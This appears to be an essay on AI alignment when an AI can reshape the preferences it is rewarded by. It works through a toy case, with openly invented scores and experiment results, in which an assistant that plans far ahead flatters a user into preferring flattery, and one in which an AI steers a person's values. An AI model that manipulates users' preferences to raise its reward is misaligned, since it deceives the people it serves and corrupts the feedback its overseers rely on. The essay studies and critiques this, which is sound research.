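Suppose Tom shows an assistant a new story every week. He slightly prefers candid comments and is glad that he does. After three weeks of flattery, though, he would prefer flattery and be glad of that instead. These invented scores show how much he would value each kind of comment.

| Tom's preferences | Candid comment | Flattering comment |
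|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 4 |
| After three weeks of flattery | 1 | 8 |

If the assistant is always candid, its total score after n weeks is 5n. If it always flatters him, the total is

3 × 4 + 8(n − 3) = 8n − 12.

The totals are equal at four weeks, and flattery is ahead from the fifth week on. After ten weeks, flattery totals 68 and candour 50. An assistant that plans one week ahead will be candid, but one that plans ten weeks ahead will score higher by changing Tom's preferences, even though nobody told it to manipulate him. Ten weeks of flattery are worth only 40 by the preferences Tom had at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change in this way.

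Asking Tom what he wants to want won't reveal the problem if the interviewer waits until the tenth week, because the assistant has changed his second-order preference too. The same difficulty affects a proposal in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which would allow an AI system to follow a course of action only if the person endorses it afterwards. It writes the degree of endorsement as

J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T),

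where τ is everything that happened and θ_T stands for the person's preferences at the end. Tom would endorse the ten weeks of flattery because of the preferences that the flattery gave him.

*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the result depends on when someone asks, and mentions the alternative of requiring endorsement over a longer period. That would help if Tom regretted the flattery after a few months without the assistant, but not if the change lasted.

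The assistant could instead follow Tom's original preferences, but this would also rule out changes for the better. The participant who had once been willing to have an abortion now thinks she has matured, and her younger self might well have refused to become the person she is today. Requiring approval both before and after a change would be safer, but it would still block improvements that people can appreciate only after making them.

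One compromise, based on Yudkowsky's idea of distance, is to let the assistant change Tom only in ways he would readily accept if someone explained them to him now. This works less well the more skilled the explainer is, because Tom might readily accept almost anything from a persuasive enough assistant.

Armstrong noticed that an AI system trying to respect someone's future values can still have a reason to interfere with them. Suppose the system predicts that one of the person's values will end up with a weight of either 0 or 100, with equal probability. It plans for the average, 50, which will be wrong in both cases. If the person also wants the system's goals to match her own, it can satisfy that preference by steering her towards 50.

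Edelman and colleagues list how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation as an open question. A randomised experiment could answer part of it. Researchers would first ask people which kind of feedback they prefer and which they would like to prefer. They would then randomly assign each person to an assistant that favours candour, one that favours flattery, or no assistant, and compare the groups after three months.

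| Assistant | Prefer candid feedback | Endorse the preference they have |
|---|---|---|
| Favours candour | 80% | 90% |
| Favours flattery | 30% | 90% |
| None | 55% | 90% |

Whether people preferred candour depended heavily on which assistant they had used, but every group was equally happy with the preference they ended up with. A company that looked only at the last column would conclude that both assistants respected their users' considered values. Answers from before the experiment would show how many people had moved towards the preference they originally wanted and how many had moved away from it and then approved of the change.

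Researchers could test the moral graph the same way, by randomly splitting the participants in half and giving the chatbot interviewer different leanings for each half. If the two halves produced similar graphs, the values in them would be more likely to come from the participants than from the interviewer.
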